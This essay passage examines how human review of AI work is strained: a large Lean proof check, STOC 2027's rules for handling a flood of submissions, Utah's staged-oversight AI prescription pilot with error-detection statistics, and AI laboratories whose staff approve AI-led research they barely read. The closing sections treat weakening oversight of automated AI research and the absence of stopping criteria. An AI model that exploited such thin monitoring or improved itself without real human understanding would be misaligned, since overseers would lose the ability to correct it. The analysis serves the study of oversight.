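The reader, or someone the reader trusts, must also run the code. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. The independent check therefore depended on equipment from the company whose work was under review, and few outsiders could check code this size without borrowing a machine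 in the same way. Lean has also had a soundness bug, which could let it accept an invalid proof, so a proof that passes is extremely strong evidence but not quite a guarantee.

### A conference with twice as many papers

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, tried to protect its reviewers by setting experimental rules for its 2027 edition before the papers arrived. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), was that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

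The conference had received about 800 submissions for each of the previous two editions. The public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November. If the same reviewers worked the same hours, each paper would get about half as much attention. The total might have been higher without the limit of five, but nobody can tell by how much.

The submission limit reduces volume only for the most prolific authors. Someone who would have sent 20 papers now sends five, but the limit doesn't affect 400 people who each send two papers instead of one. Publishing the names penalizes authors for careless submissions, just as Catalini and colleagues want liability to penalize firms for the errors they let through. Like a comprehension audit, the video is meant to show that the author understands the work, but viewers can't interrupt with questions, so an author could read out an explanation that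 a model wrote.

A video may still save time if it lets a reviewer discover in ten minutes that an author cannot explain the central idea. Reviewing is still under way, so it is unknown whether this happens often enough to justify 1,665 videos. The committee could find out by having some reviewers score papers before and after watching the videos and counting how many scores change.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

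On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Physician oversight decreases in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

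Each stage protects patients less than the one before. In the second, the patient may already be using the cream when the physician finds the error, and in the third, physicians will never see most errors. The case for loosening review therefore depends on what can be learned from the first 500 patients.

| True rate of wrong prescriptions | Chance of at least one among 100 patients | Chance of at least one among 500 | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
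|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | Over 99% | About 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | About 30,000 |

The first stage would probably expose a system that errs once in 50 prescriptions, and the second would almost certainly expose one that errs once in 100. Neither is likely to expose an error that occurs once in 1,000. Even with no errors found among 500 patients, the error rate could be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. A physician who catches every error would have a 39% chance of finding a one-in-1,000 error among 500 patients, and one who misses 30% of errors would have a 30% chance.

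A physician checking a weekly sample of 20 patients would take nearly three years to reach 3,000. Decisions about rare kinds of patient are even harder to validate. If 2% of patients have a condition that makes a treatment unsuitable, the first 500 will include about ten of them. Even if all ten decisions were correct, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 26%.

Whether a physician should spend time checking for such errors depends on the risk exposure. Suppose an error occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions. If it costs $100, for sore skin and a wasted tube of cream, the exposure is ten cents per patient, which is too little to justify a physician's time. If it costs $100,000, the exposure is $100 per patient and the check is worth keeping. Utah has kept most losses near the lower figure by limiting the AI to skin treatments. It would be a mistake to use the same numbers of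 patients for a drug with dangerous side effects.

Boehm would have liked the pilot's small first commitment and the larger ones that follow. But in his model a project moves to the next stage when it has resolved particular risks, whereas this pilot moves on after a set number of patients. The hundredth patient is a sensible point for a review, but the review needs criteria for how many errors, and of what kind, would keep the pilot in its present stage or send it back. A risk-driven plan would also test rare cases directly. For example, doctors usually avoid prescribing retinoids, a group of acne creams, during pregnancy. Two hundred invented patients, some of them pregnant and some who mention it only in passing, would test the AI on that point better than thousands of ordinary prescriptions, without harming anyone. Mixing the same invented patients into the physician's queue would measure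 the physician's false acceptance rate.

The pilot is two months old, so it has produced no evidence yet about how well the AI prescribes or how well the physicians check it. The fairest comparison will be with doctors who treat acne without AI, since they make mistakes too. If both error rates are well under 1%, a sample of 500 is too small to show whether the AI makes fewer mistakes.

### Inside the AI laboratories

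The companies that build AI models also use them most heavily, so their staff may be reaching the limits of human review earlier than others. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2026 prediction that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. The prediction follows from Amdahl's law, but review slows a company down only while the company requires it.

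Remarks by staff at AI laboratories suggest that some of them no longer check AI-generated work as they used to. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, the researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff now have to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier.

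These are a few people's impressions, and people who are struck by a change are more likely to write about it. They don't show how much code goes unread across either company. But they come from employees and could make their employers look careless, which makes them more credible than praise would be.

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work and was at least a collaborator on more than 90%. The terms come from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. An AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. By this definition, an experiment that Claude ran counts toward the 26% whether an engineer spends a day examining it or approves it after a glance at the summary.

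Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described four steps in adopting AI and placed Anthropic at the third, moving towards the fourth. At the third step, automatic reviews and controls on what the agents receive do most of the checking, and people handle only the exceptions. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them, and people set the direction and step in when something looks wrong. This role is monitoring, which does not fit easily with a definition of leading in which a person approves the outputs, unless not objecting counts as approval.

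OpenAI reports similar measures, including how often its agents succeed and how often people have to intervene, for tasks of different lengths. The intervention rate comes closest to measuring oversight, but a low rate, like the 93% approval rate among Claude Code users, could reflect either good agents or inattentive people. People may also intervene because a program crashed, without understanding why. OpenAI could learn more by closely re-examining a random sample of the tasks in which nobody intervened.

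According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has said what value of any of these measures would make it slow down. In Boehm's terms, the companies observe the project but have no milestone at which the evidence could lead them to stop it. Choosing such a value would be difficult. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, 14 ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk, but some doubted that anyone could draw a useful red line. One objected that making a line more concrete also makes it less relevant to the danger.

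Bodkin and colleagues judge the companies' practice against a 2024 statement in which scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding does not meet this standard. This reading is demanding because people approve many things they only partly understand, based on tests or a colleague's word. It is more persuasive for irreversible decisions than for ordinary code, much of which a company can repair later.

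Some of the laboratories' work is hard to repair. Sumner's team could correct each of its 19 faults with a small change once someone had found it, but a company that trains a model the wrong way because of a faulty experiment may have to train it again at great expense. The fault may also not show in the model's behaviour at all. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a check just before public release comes after the model has begun contributing to its successor.
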